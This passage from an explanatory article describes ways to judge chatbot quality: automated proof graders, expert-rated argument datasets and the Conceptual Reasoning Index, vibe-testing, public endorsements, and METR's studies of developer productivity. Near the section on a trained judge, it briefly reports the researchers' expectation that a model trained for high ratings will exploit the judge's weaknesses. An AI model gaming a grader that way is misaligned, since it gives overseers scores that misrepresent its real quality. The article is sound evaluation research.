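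An organizer could therefore ask judges to try at least one example before accepting any answer, even when nothing looks suspicious. For the patient with the positive test, judges would count the ill and the healthy people who test positive, which would show them that the 90% answer is wrong despite its professional-looking table. They could run code on unusual inputs, and check an argument's references by looking in the source for the sentence that supports the disputed claim.

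Automated checking can direct experts to possible errors. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), an AI check flagged 29 errors in proofs written by Claude Opus. Two experts examined each proof with the AI's explanation of the alleged error, and confirmed 26. The other three proofs were correct. The AI had rejected them because they omitted a case that a longer human proof covered but the question had not asked for. The experts' review does not show how many errors the AI failed to flag.

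Automated judges can also mistake a polished proof for a sound one. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) found that its grading program sometimes gave high marks to proofs that had all the expected sections and lemmas but a false central claim. The program marked 10.8% of proofs too high by more than one point and 12.2% too low, so its average could look accurate while many individual grades were wrong.

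*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports a similar limitation in a program that grades proofs. Its average grades for 14 models correlated closely with those of human experts (0.96 on basic problems and 0.93 on advanced ones), but it occasionally missed high-level logical errors in individual proofs or graded correct but unconventional solutions too harshly. A program can therefore rank models well and still misjudge whether a particular proof is valid.

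Warnings may help when experts cannot check everything. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 doctors with AI training assessed six cases, three of them with planted errors in ChatGPT-5.1's advice. One group saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a medical test, along with a traffic-light signal and an accuracy rating for each case. Three other language models supplied the ratings. That group scored 7.6 points higher than doctors who saw only the advice (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). Because the group saw the test accuracy and the case-by-case signals together, the trial cannot show which one helped.

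Asking another chatbot to criticize every answer is less promising if the judge simply reads its objections. In an experiment by Palta and colleagues, such arguments lowered people's ratings of correct answers by 1.1 to 1.4 points, but lowered their ratings of wrong answers by only about half a point.

An organizer can test any of these remedies with the same mixture of correct and wrong answers, giving the remedy to a randomly chosen half of the judges. If the remedy reduces acceptance of wrong answers from 60% to 40% and of correct answers from 90% to 85%, the gap between the two rates grows from 30 points to 45, which means the judges are better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. If both rates fall by 20 points, the gap stays the same and the judges have only become harder to convince.

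## Measuring reasoning when there is no answer key

A test with deliberately wrong answers works only if the organizer knows which answers are wrong. Nobody can write such a test about whether insects are conscious, because philosophers still disagree. Decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose, has similar disputes, and nobody can grade a forecast about AI in 2040 until then. A judge who reads a chatbot's essay on such a question may find it very deep but have no way to check that impression.

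The standard for depth can also shift. *A Failure of Expectation Calibration* (Weinberg, 2026) describes a three-year study in which 16 philosophers assessed anonymized answers to philosophical questions. As they became more familiar with generative AI, they gave it more credit for formal competence but drew sharper limits around what they considered genuinely philosophical thinking. The group was small, and the philosophers may have been right to refine their views. But a verdict such as "this is real philosophy" could mean something different in the third year than in the first.

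Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) suggest in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* that when there is no answer key, raters can judge single arguments and leave the conclusion open. For example, nobody can look up whether utilitarianism, the view that people should do whatever produces the most well-being overall, is true. But if someone defends it only for a finite world, an objection about infinite amounts of well-being is nearly irrelevant, and supporters and opponents of utilitarianism can both see that.

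### Rating one objection at a time

The dataset, Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), contained 560 position texts, 1,461 critiques of them and 2,140 expert ratings by August 2026, according to *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026). The topics include ethics, decision theory, politics and the risks of AI. The researchers took positions from books, blogs, student coursework and other sources, and wrote others themselves or with a model's help. In the 2025 version, people wrote about half of the critiques and models wrote the rest.

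An expert reads a position and a critique without being told who wrote the critique, then scores the critique from 0 to 1 on seven criteria:

- **Centrality:** how much the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false.
- **Strength:** how far the critique refutes those claims.
- **Correctness:** what proportion of the critique is true.
- **Clarity:** how well a careful reader can work out what it means.
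- **Dead weight:** how much of it is irrelevant content.
- **Single issue:** whether it sticks to one objection.
- **Overall:** how good it is, all things considered.

Centrality and strength have a numerical meaning. Suppose a position is that X and Y are independent, each has a 50% chance of being true, and Z will happen if either is true. Z then has a 75% chance, which drops by a third, to 50%, if X is false. A critique that attacks only X therefore has a centrality of about 1/3. If the critique makes X half as believable as before, its strength is 0.5. The share of the position that the critique refutes is the product of the two, 1/6. The expert starts the overall rating from this product, then adjusts it for insight, clarity and errors.

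Several rules prevent critiques from earning credit for merely seeming rigorous. Appeals to authority and general complaints that the position fails to justify its claims add nothing to a critique's strength. A remark that the position ignores the "nuanced complexities of the issue" counts as dead weight unless the critic explains which complexities and why they matter.

Rating a short critique takes five to 15 minutes. At ten minutes each, 2,140 ratings would take more than 350 hours.

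### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

Many philosophers hold that purely factual premises can't establish what someone ought to do. One position in the dataset gives this argument as a counterexample: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline; all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true; therefore, Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. Both premises seem factual, since the first is about what a person believes and the second is about whether her beliefs are true, yet the conclusion is moral.

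The first premise only reports a belief, so someone who thinks Bertie should stay single could accept it. The critique that this premise already contains an "ought" is therefore wrong. Another critique is that the second premise implies a moral claim, because if all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, then whenever she believes that someone ought to do something, he ought to do it.

Three experts rated both critiques, and Cooper and colleagues also published the ratings that Claude Opus 4 gave the first one.

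| Criterion | First premise: experts | First premise: Opus 4 | Second premise: experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Strength | 0.00 to 0.10 | 0.9 | 1.00 |
| Correctness | 0.00 to 0.20 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Clarity | 1.00 | 1.0 | 0.90 to 1.00 |
| Dead weight | 0.00 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Overall | 0.00 to 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.95 to 1.00 |

Opus 4's explanation goes through the criteria in order, under headings, and calls the bad critique "excellent". The explanation notes that the premise describes a belief, but then treats the belief's content as if the premise asserted it. A reader who skimmed the explanation might well be impressed. This was one of Opus 4's largest errors on the dataset, and Cooper and colleagues consider it fairly typical, in that the model reached a wrong conclusion without much reasoning.

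### From ratings to a score

According to Epoch AI's page about the test, a model's LMCA score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the average of the experts' overall ratings, multiplied by 100. Being harsh across the board does not lower the score, so a model that gave every critique exactly half the experts' average rating would still score 100. A model that gave high and low ratings without regard to quality would score about zero.

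The 2025 paper mainly used a different measure, based on pairs of critiques of the same position. If an expert rates two critiques 0.45 and 0.43 and the model puts them in the opposite order, the error is 0.02, the difference between the expert's ratings. If the model reverses the two critiques about Aunt Dahlia, the error is close to 1. The average error over all pairs was 0.173 for random ratings and 0.080 for GPT-5, the lowest of 42 models.

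The order of the models broadly matched their general ability. Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose answers the law professors liked so much, came 11th with an error of 0.115, and its gap to GPT-5 is too large for chance to explain easily. The law professors were choosing answers for students, so their preference and this score could both be accurate measures of different things.

### How far the experts agree

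Emery Cooper, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, rated all but 16 of the 1,461 critiques. The other experts together rated fewer than half of them, so for most critiques the "average of the experts" is one person's rating, nearly always Cooper's.

One critique in the dataset argues that lack of money restricts a person's freedom. Cooper gave it 0.35 overall, while three colleagues gave it 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78. If Cooper had been the only rater, a model that agreed with her colleagues would have lost points.

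Cooper and colleagues tested how common such disagreements are by comparing other experts' ratings with Cooper's first ratings of the same critiques. The figures are weighted averages of the differences across the criteria, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Second expert | Critiques in common | Expert's difference from Cooper | GPT-5's difference from Cooper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caspar Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
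| Alexander Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |
| Chi Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |

All three were closer to Cooper than the best model of 2025 was. In another test, four experts independently rated 52 critiques, and two others rated some of them. They then discussed their disagreements for seven or eight hours. They were told to change a rating only if an argument persuaded them, not because they were outnumbered. Their ratings differed from the final average by 0.08 to 0.13 before the discussion and by 0.06 to 0.07 after it. GPT-5's ratings differed from that average by 0.17.

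The first ratings are better evidence than the final ones, since people who talk for eight hours may converge for social reasons. The final average also includes the experts' own ratings, which gives them an advantage over GPT-5. Still, three large disagreements remained after the discussion, so the experts did not simply defer to one another. They also largely agreed on how strong one critique was despite disagreeing about whether its conclusion was true, and the method needs raters to judge these separately.

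These results show that a small group of like-minded researchers can apply the rubric consistently. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that philosophers outside the group might apply it differently. Agreement was lower in the closest independent comparison, *The Counterexample Game* (Drucker and Mahowald, 2026), in which the two researchers and three philosophy graduate students judged 60 counterexamples that Claude Opus 4.5 had proposed to definitions of everyday concepts. Pairs of judges agreed on whether a counterexample was valid in 57% to 78% of cases. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, ranged from 0.10 to 0.38. These judges had to accept or reject each counterexample and did not discuss their verdicts, so LMCA's detailed rubric may partly explain its higher agreement.

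An automated judge would have made the results look better. Opus 4.5 accepted 60% of the counterexamples, while the people accepted 32% on average. One counterexample said that children's make-believe is a game even though it has no fixed rules. Four of the five people rejected it, but Opus accepted it and cited the views of psychologists and game theorists. LMCA's rubric would ignore that kind of support.

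An organizer comparing chatbots on strategy or policy could use the same method on a small scale. She could take the main objection from each chatbot's answer, have two experts rate its centrality and strength separately, and ask them to discuss any overall ratings that differ by more than 0.3. The product of centrality and strength is more useful than either alone, because experts often divide credit differently between the two. For one critique of approval voting, two of the raters gave strengths of 0.94 and 0.55, but their products were 0.32 and 0.28.

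### Checking whether answers fit together

Even when nobody knows the right answer, some sets of answers can't all be right. For example, a model might estimate a 40% chance that a law on AI will pass, and a 10% chance of a serious accident if it passes or 30% if it doesn't. Those estimates imply an overall accident chance of 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 30%, or 22%. If the model gives 35% when prompted for the overall chance directly, at least one of its four numbers is wrong.

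ACCoRD, the second test from the same team, applies this idea to conceptual questions. Separate copies of a model give probabilities or preference rankings, and the test checks whether their answers are logically consistent. For example, the probability of A can't be lower than the probability of A and B together. A model generated nearly 14,000 checks of 18 types, and the researchers use the 567 they approved by hand.

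Inconsistent ratings suggest that a model judges reasoning poorly, but a model can also be consistently wrong. In *a preliminary experiment regarding consistency as a measure*, Oesterheld had 32 models rate LMCA critiques and lightly reworded versions of them. Models that agreed more with the experts tended to rate the two versions more similarly, but the correlation was only 0.38, and it fell to 0.19 when he included one extremely inconsistent model. GPT-4.1 Nano was among the most consistent models, yet its rankings of critiques in the 2025 paper were no better than random.

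Across different prompts for one small model, GPT-5 Nano, the correlation between consistency and accuracy was 0.24. For an older model, Claude 3 Haiku, it was close to zero. So making a model more consistent might make it reason slightly better, but the evidence is weak.

Consistency seems more informative about probabilities that researchers can check. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested seven leading models on the rule used in the example about the law and found that coherence varied about 4.5-fold between them. It also reports that a model's answers were more likely to be wrong where they were persistently incoherent.

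### Decision theory with correct answers

The third test, DTBench, consists of multiple-choice questions about situations like Newcomb's problem. In the usual version, a very reliable predictor offers you an opaque box and a transparent box that contains $1,000. She has put $1 million in the opaque box only if she predicted that you would take just that box. Evidential decision theory recommends taking only the opaque box. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, people who do this get $990,000 on average, and people who take both boxes get $11,000. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because your choice can't change what is already in them.

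Questions about what a decision theory implies can have definite answers, even though philosophers disagree about which theory is right. DTBench has 407 such questions. Oesterheld, who has published on decision theory, wrote most of them, and Cooper checked every answer. Another 130 questions, which are not scored, ask for a model's own view, such as whether to take one box in Newcomb's problem. Guessing would get 40% of the scored questions right, according to Epoch AI, and the best possible score is at or near 100%. Claude Fable 5 had reached 98% by August 2026, so the test can no longer separate the leading models.

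### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

The Conceptual Reasoning Index combines the three tests, with a weight of 60% for LMCA and 20% each for ACCoRD and DTBench. Zero corresponds to random guessing. The ceiling is below 100 because the experts' ratings contain some noise. Cooper and colleagues estimate that even a perfect judge of arguments would score only about 85 on LMCA, so the highest realistic index score is

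0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91.

On 10 August 2026, Claude Opus 5 led with a score of 73.6 (± 2.1). Scores had risen roughly linearly since late 2024, and the researchers loosely expected the best models to approach the LMCA ceiling in about a year. The August results do not include later models such as Claude Fable 5.2, so buyers should check the index's website for newer scores.

Claude Fable 5, Muse Spark 1.2 and Gemini 3.6 Flash led their companies' models on many other benchmarks, but each company had another model that did better on the index. A company's strongest general model may therefore not be its best one for helping with arguments about AI policy. Fable's score also partly reflects Opus 5's performance, because the researchers used Opus 5's answers to the questions Fable refused.

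Two of the index's six creators work at Anthropic, whose model ranked first. Nothing suggests they favoured it, but outsiders can't easily check, because Redwood shares the LMCA dataset only on request. The restriction does make the critiques less likely to end up in a model's training data. Epoch AI's republished scores come from the index's own leaderboard, so they aren't independent confirmation.

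A larger limitation is that the index measures how well a model judges arguments, whereas most users want it to produce them. Someone can recognize a good objection without being able to think of one. To test how well a model produces arguments, the researchers have it write a new critique, which a second model rates after seeing expert ratings of other critiques of the same position. They call the second model's ratings fairly accurate and hope to add such a measure to the index.

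Drucker and Mahowald had Opus 4.5 find a counterexample to a simple definition, repair the definition, find a counterexample to the new version, and so on. Opus, a lenient judge, accepted 69% of the counterexamples from the first round but only 17% to 30% of those from the sixth to the tenth. When they ran the exercise for 50 rounds with three other models, the definitions grew from 11 words to 95 on average, but Opus's ratings of their accuracy stopped rising after the second round. Many of the 95-word definitions would probably look more careful than shorter ones that were just as good, though Drucker and Mahowald did not have people rate them, and current models may do better.

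### Does reasoning at length help?

On Arena's expert prompts, models that reason at length before answering usually did better than in the general ranking. But the 2025 LMCA paper found that such reasoning did not typically improve a model's ratings of arguments. It made ten comparisons, each between the same model with and without reasoning or between two closely related models. The reasoning version had a lower error in six, a higher error in three and the same error in one, and most of the differences were well within the margin of error.

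The two findings are compatible because they concern different tasks. Arena's visitors vote on answers to hard questions, many of which probably involve programming or mathematics. Developers train models to reason at length mainly on such problems, where a program can check the result. Cooper and colleagues suspect that this training does not carry over well to philosophy.

The comparisons also differ. Arena compared one group of models with another, and the reasoning models may have had other advantages. The LMCA prompt included "think step by step" for every model, so even the versions without special training wrote out some reasoning first. The LMCA experiment therefore tested the effect of the extra training rather than the effect of thinking.

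A later result suggests that thinking does help some models. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* compared ratings that models gave immediately with ratings they gave after working through the critique. For Claude Opus 4.8, reasoning reduced the pairwise error by 23%, from 0.0651 to 0.0501. For Qwen 3.6-27B, a much smaller, downloadable model, the error fell by only 8%, from 0.1082 to 0.0997. The exact gains are uncertain because the immediate and reasoned ratings used different scales and numbers of attempts. A buyer who needs a model to help with disputed questions could try both settings on a few arguments that her own experts have rated.

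### A judge trained on expert ratings

The same project used the LMCA ratings to train Qwen 3.6-27B as an automated judge that would read a critique and immediately predict the expert's rating. The researchers repeated the training five times, each time holding back a different set of critiques for testing. The trained judge did better than the original model every time and closed about half of the gap to Opus.

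Most of the improvement was in rating bad critiques. One test set contained 100 critiques that the experts had rated 0.1 or lower. The original Qwen gave a rating of at least 0.9 to 29% of those written by models and 10% of those written by people. After training, it rated none of them that high.

The original judge may have mistaken fluent, confident prose for good reasoning, as many people do. But the dataset's creators deliberately included model-written critiques that other automated judges had overrated or disagreed about, so these were unusually likely to fool a model.

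The trained judge could also have scored well by recognizing the writer's style, without following the argument. In LMCA, critiques by models are disproportionately weak, and the long ones that the researchers wrote themselves are almost always strong. To test for this, the researchers had the judge rate reworded versions of the critiques. Its ratings hardly changed, and it kept its advantage over the original Qwen. On Mandarin translations, the trained judge did worse than the original in two of the five runs. When the researchers trained one version for four times as long, its error on the translations was 0.055, down from 0.098 before any training and almost the same as its error in English.

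These results make it unlikely that the judge relies on particular words. It could still respond to features that survive rewording and translation, such as length, vagueness or the type of objection. A harder test would reverse the usual pattern by giving weak arguments the style of the researchers' own critiques and strong arguments the style of a chatbot. Reliance on these features will matter more if developers use such a judge to train other models, as the researchers hope. Training a model to get high ratings will lead it to exploit any weaknesses in the judge, which the researchers expect to be a major problem.

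## Weighing endorsements, personal tests and self-reported benefits

Most people choose a chatbot by briefly trying it on their own work rather than by using a rubric or a panel of experts, and some publish their opinions. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) studied this habit, known as vibe-testing. They surveyed 51 volunteers from social media, nearly all of them technical people who used AI every day, and collected 40 public comparisons from blogs, forums, news sites and YouTube.

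### What people try and what they look for

Of the 51 volunteers, 82% had vibe-tested a model. They mostly gave it tasks from their own work or read two models' answers side by side. Some made vague requests on purpose, ran the same prompt several times to see whether the answer changed, or reused a few favourite prompts on every new release. When Itzhak and colleagues asked how they judged the answers, 92% mentioned correctness, 59% clarity and 41% how well the answer fitted the way they work. People who look for correctness can still accept a polished wrong answer.

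Most of the volunteers (86%) had used a model that felt significantly different from what its test scores suggested. They thought the tests didn't measure how well a model suited their work and the style they preferred.

The public comparisons show how personal these tests are. In one from the technology site Tom's Guide, the reviewer wanted a cooking-themed explanation that a non-technical reader could follow, and liked answers that were intuitive and familiar. Another reviewer could use the same prompt and look for the same qualities but prefer the other model. Itzhak and colleagues vibe-tested models themselves to choose the two that helped them sort the comparisons.

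The prompts in a personal test come from the person who will use the model, which is a big advantage over a public leaderboard. But it usually involves only a few prompts, the tester knows which model she is using, and she may not write anything down. Her standards can also rise between one model and the next, as Arena voters' standards did.

### Turning vibe-testing into an experiment

Itzhak and colleagues describe vibe-testing as choosing what to ask and what to look for in the answer, and they built a program that imitates both choices. It starts from a short description of a user, such as a novice learning Python. A language model rewrites standard programming problems as that user might phrase them, and automated judges then compare two models' answers from the user's point of view. If only one answer passes the problem's tests, it wins. Otherwise, the winner is based on the judges'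 preferences, with more weight on the qualities the user cares about.

The table shows how often GPT-5.1 beat GPT-OSS-20B, a much smaller model that anyone can download, on 100 problems. Ties made up at most 3% of comparisons and don't count as wins.

| Simulated user | Original prompts | Reworded without personal detail | Personalized prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 3% | 6% | 77% |
| Intermediate learner | 1% | 2% | 55% |
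| AI researcher | 8% | 10% | 43% |
| Advanced developer | 91% | 93% | 58% |

With the original prompts, the beginner seemed to prefer the small model, GPT-OSS-20B, almost every time. It explained its code at length like a tutor, which suited a beginner, while GPT-5.1 tended to give a short solution. When the prompt included a description of the user, GPT-5.1 adapted and won most of the comparisons. Neutral rewording made little difference, so the personal detail probably caused the change.

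Someone who tests models without giving them any context is therefore partly testing their default style. If she normally tells a chatbot who she is and what she wants, she should do so in the test as well.

The size of the effect is uncertain. The four users were invented, GPT-5.1 rewrote the prompts, and both models being compared were among the judges. Results were mostly similar when another model did the rewriting. Six graduate students also checked the judges' verdicts. Their agreement with the judges was good on the original prompts but low on the personalized ones, where the sample was too small for a firm conclusion.

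### Why an endorsement is weaker than the test behind it

A person who vibe-tests a model at least knows what she tried and how often it failed. People who read her endorsement usually don't.

Readers may also not know how a reviewer chose the tasks. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the writer Ethan Mollick called Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI (artificial general intelligence). Among other things, Mollick had asked it to do the most impressive thing it could, to start a profitable business and to carry out original academic research. Those tasks help show what a model can do at its best, but they reveal little about whether it will reconcile a company's invoices correctly every month. Mowshowitz was also enthusiastic, but thought that for most purposes Fable 5.2 would not be appreciably better than Opus 5.5, which is cheaper to run.

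Novelty also shapes these verdicts. Reviewers at the media company Every compared the first Fable to a "warp drive" because it was more powerful than any coding model they had tried. In September 2026, *Vibe Check* (Parrott and Shipper, 2026), the same company's review of Fable 5.1, described the earlier model as slow and hard to understand. Both descriptions may be accurate. But when models improve every few months, reviewers can truthfully call many new releases "the best I've ever used", and each will soon be surpassed.

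Endorsers may also have something to gain. A reviewer attracts readers with a strong opinion, and an employee or investor benefits if the model sells. Launch testimonials are even weaker evidence, because the developer chooses which ones to publish.

### One success among 1,000 users

Unreported failures weaken this evidence the most. In a hypothetical case, a developer releases a new model. If it is better than the old one, 4% of users will have a striking success with it, such as getting a working program from a single sentence, compared with 2% if it isn't.

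Suppose one user chooses her task in advance, tries it once and succeeds. Success is twice as likely if the model has improved (4% versus 2%), so someone who had put the probability of improvement at 50% should now put it at 67%. A failure would barely have lowered the original 50%, since it was 96% likely with an improved model and 98% likely with an unimproved one.

Now suppose that 1,000 people try the model and a reader sees one success story. If the model is unimproved, the chance that nobody has a striking success is 0.98^1000, or about one in 600 million, and it is even smaller if the model is improved. The reader was nearly certain to see a success story either way, so it gives her no reason to change her mind.

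The number of successes would be informative if she also knew how many people had tried. Forty successes among 1,000 users would favour improvement by about 2,800 to one, and 20 would favour no improvement by about 570 to one. But on social media she sees only some of the successes and hardly any of the failures. If the launch attracted 2,000 users instead of 1,000, an unimproved model would also produce about 40 successes.

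Comparing two models on tasks at which they rarely succeed also takes many attempts. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 2% and 4%, a tester would need about 1,140 attempts with each model. She would need about 93 with each if she used ordinary tasks on which one model succeeded 50% of the time and the other 70%.

### A success that anyone can check

An anecdote is much stronger evidence when it includes something other people can check. One example from 2026 concerns the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing algebra problem about formulas that move points around.

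The formula that moves the point (x, y) to (x + y², y) has a Jacobian determinant of 1 everywhere. This determinant is calculated from the formula's derivatives and measures how much the formula stretches or shrinks a small area. A second formula, which moves (u, v) to (u − v², v), puts every point back where it started. The conjecture was that whenever such a formula uses only polynomials and its determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial formula can reverse it.

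By July 2026, a counterexample that came from work with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. To check such a counterexample, a mathematician confirms that the determinant is constant and that the formula sends two different points to the same place, so no formula could send them both back. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao noted that this one is extremely quick to verify and that a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it.

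People can accept the result without trusting Fable, its users or Anthropic. The result would be just as correct if Fable had first failed on a thousand other problems, so it doesn't show how often Fable succeeds.

Most people who endorse a chatbot can't prove their claim, but they can share the full prompt, the complete answer and the exact name of the model. Ten readers could then try the same prompt, which would turn the anecdote into a small experiment.

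### Doing something once and doing it every time

A mathematician who can easily check a chatbot's answers and discard the wrong ones needs only one correct answer, but a company that uses a chatbot to answer customers needs to know how often it fails.

A short run of successes is weak evidence that a model is reliable. If a model completes *n* independent tasks without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/*n*. That limit is 10% after 30 successes, and it takes 300 to bring it down to 1%. Long tasks make the problem worse, because a model that gets each step right 98% of the time will complete 20 steps without an error only 67% of the time.

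In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's everyday work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, met the standard the group expects of an employee. An earlier Fable model had already helped settle a famous mathematical problem. These results are compatible because the mathematical result needed one good answer, whereas the office work needed many acceptable ones.

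### Two verdicts from 2025

In spring 2025, Dean Valentine, a startup founder, wrote in the title of a post that recent progress in AI models "feels mostly like bullshit". Romero (2025), in *Even Optimists Say Recent AI Progress Feels Mostly Like Bullshit*, quotes him on whether models could now do new tasks or more of people's intellectual work: "I don't think they have improved much since August." Valentine relied on his company's tests, his and his colleagues' impressions, and similar stories from other founders, so he had more evidence than most people who post their opinions of AI models.

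In November 2025, Anthropic staff who used Claude Opus 4.5 heavily reported large productivity gains when the company surveyed them. Hjalmar Wijk, in a post that the forum user wunan reproduced, described the result as "a median self-reported uplift of 2X (mean over 3X!)". Wijk suspected that the figures were inflated. Fewer than 20 people had answered, and they worked for the company that made the model.

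Valentine's claim was about useful work, so the Remote Labor Index is a fair test of it. In the index, AI agents attempt real freelance projects, and people judge whether each result is at least as good as the paid professional's. When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. This result fits his complaint that models with impressive scores were much less impressive at work. The index began too late to show whether models had improved in the months he was writing about.

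His verdict would have been a badly misleading guide to the following year, though. Human Progress' *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives a later score of 16.1% for Claude Fable 5, about twice Claude Opus 4.8's. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

Scores on tests of software skills also rose quickly. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures how long a task can be, in human working time, for a model to complete it about half the time. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that this was about five hours for Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. The 12-hour estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In January, Cotra, who works at METR, had published forecasts for the end of 2026.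 By early March, they already felt much too conservative to her.

The claim from Anthropic's staff is harder to test because it concerns how much faster people work with AI than they would without it. METR had already run an experiment on that question.

### Developers who felt faster

Between February and June 2025, METR studied 16 experienced open-source developers working on 246 tasks in their own projects. The developers described each task in advance, and METR then decided at random whether they could use AI for it. Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, as METR (2026) recounts, but afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster.

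A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI thus took about 119 minutes with it, while the developer thought it had taken about 80. The 95% interval for the slowdown is 2% to 39%, so the true effect could have been close to zero, but a 20% saving is far outside that range. The trial is therefore better evidence that developers misjudged the effect of AI than that AI slowed them down by any particular amount.

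Developers can easily misjudge how much time a model saves them, because they never find out how long the same task would have taken without it. They may also remember how little effort they spent and forget the time spent waiting or fixing the model's code.

The result applies to experienced people working with early 2025 tools on code they knew well. It does not show that AI slows everyone down, and the tools have changed a great deal since then.

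### The tasks that developers kept out of the trial

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. The first results came out in February 2026.

| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

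Both groups in the second trial seem to have worked faster with AI, but both intervals include zero. A doubling of speed, which Anthropic's heavy users reported a few months into the trial, would have cut the developers' time by 50%, which is well outside both intervals.

However, that comparison is biased against AI because many developers no longer wanted to work without it. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of the participants said they had withheld some tasks from the study because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

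In an invented example, a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. With AI, three of them take two hours each and the other seven still take ten, so her total falls from 100 hours to 76, a saving of 24%. If she holds back the three that AI speeds up and submits only the other seven, the trial will find no saving.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put more people off taking part. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken. METR concluded that by early 2026 AI was probably speeding developers up, and by more than the trial showed, but that the results were very weak evidence of how much.

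People turned down paid work to avoid giving up AI, which shows that they valued it. But the developers in the first trial also believed that AI was helping them, so strong attachment to a tool doesn't prove that it saves time.

### What 349 workers said

In May 2026, METR published a survey of 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers, academics and founders, that distinguished between gains in speed and gains in value. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive display of her data in an hour instead of a week. She finishes much faster, but the gain in value is small if the display hardly matters to her project.

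The median worker reported doing tasks three times as fast with AI, but the median reported gain in value was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how the question was worded. One question asked how many copies of the worker, without AI, the team would need to replace her. Another asked how long the same valuable work would have taken her without AI. Two of the questions should have produced nearly the same answer but did not, so a single multiplier from a survey is less precise than it looks.

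Looking back, the same workers put their gain in value in March 2025 at 1.3 times. In the first trial, which was running at that time, AI made developers slower. The two results don't contradict each other, because the trial involved different workers and jobs and measured speed, not value. Still, the trial gives some reason to doubt the remembered figure.

METR examined the seven people whose answers implied the largest gains, at least tenfold on two or more of the questions about value.

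| What METR concluded | People |
|---|---|
| Public work was available, and the person had overstated the gain | 2 |
| The claims did not match what METR thought agents could do | 2 |
| Agents did seem to produce an impressive amount of work, but this was a gain in quantity more than value | 1 |
| Too little information to tell | 2 |

None of the seven claims held up as a tenfold gain in value. Seven is a small number, and outsiders could see the work behind only the first two judgements. The other five depend partly on METR's sense of what is plausible, which may also be wrong. METR's employees reported smaller gains than any other group in the survey. They knew about the first trial, which may have made them more accurate or just more cautious.

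The survey doesn't represent technical workers in general. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and many of the other respondents came from its staff's contacts.

Surveys inside AI companies have similar weaknesses. A poll of 130 people at Anthropic led to a widely discussed claim that its model Mythos had made staff four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objects that the public can't tell what the figure means. The ambiguity matters a lot, because if a researcher spends a quarter of her time writing code and does that part four times as fast, the same work still takes 81% as long, and she is only 1.23 times as fast overall.

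Counting output avoids asking people how they feel, but it also requires assumptions. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that this implied coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. The calculation assumes that each line of code is worth as much as before and that the code has not become wordier. Others at METR disagree with it.

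### Anthropic's progress and what it implies about self-reports

In November 2026, METR published a much larger investigation. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal test scores, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025.

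The main public evidence that Anthropic's models are improving faster comes from the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

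Readers can't check all of this. METR says in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

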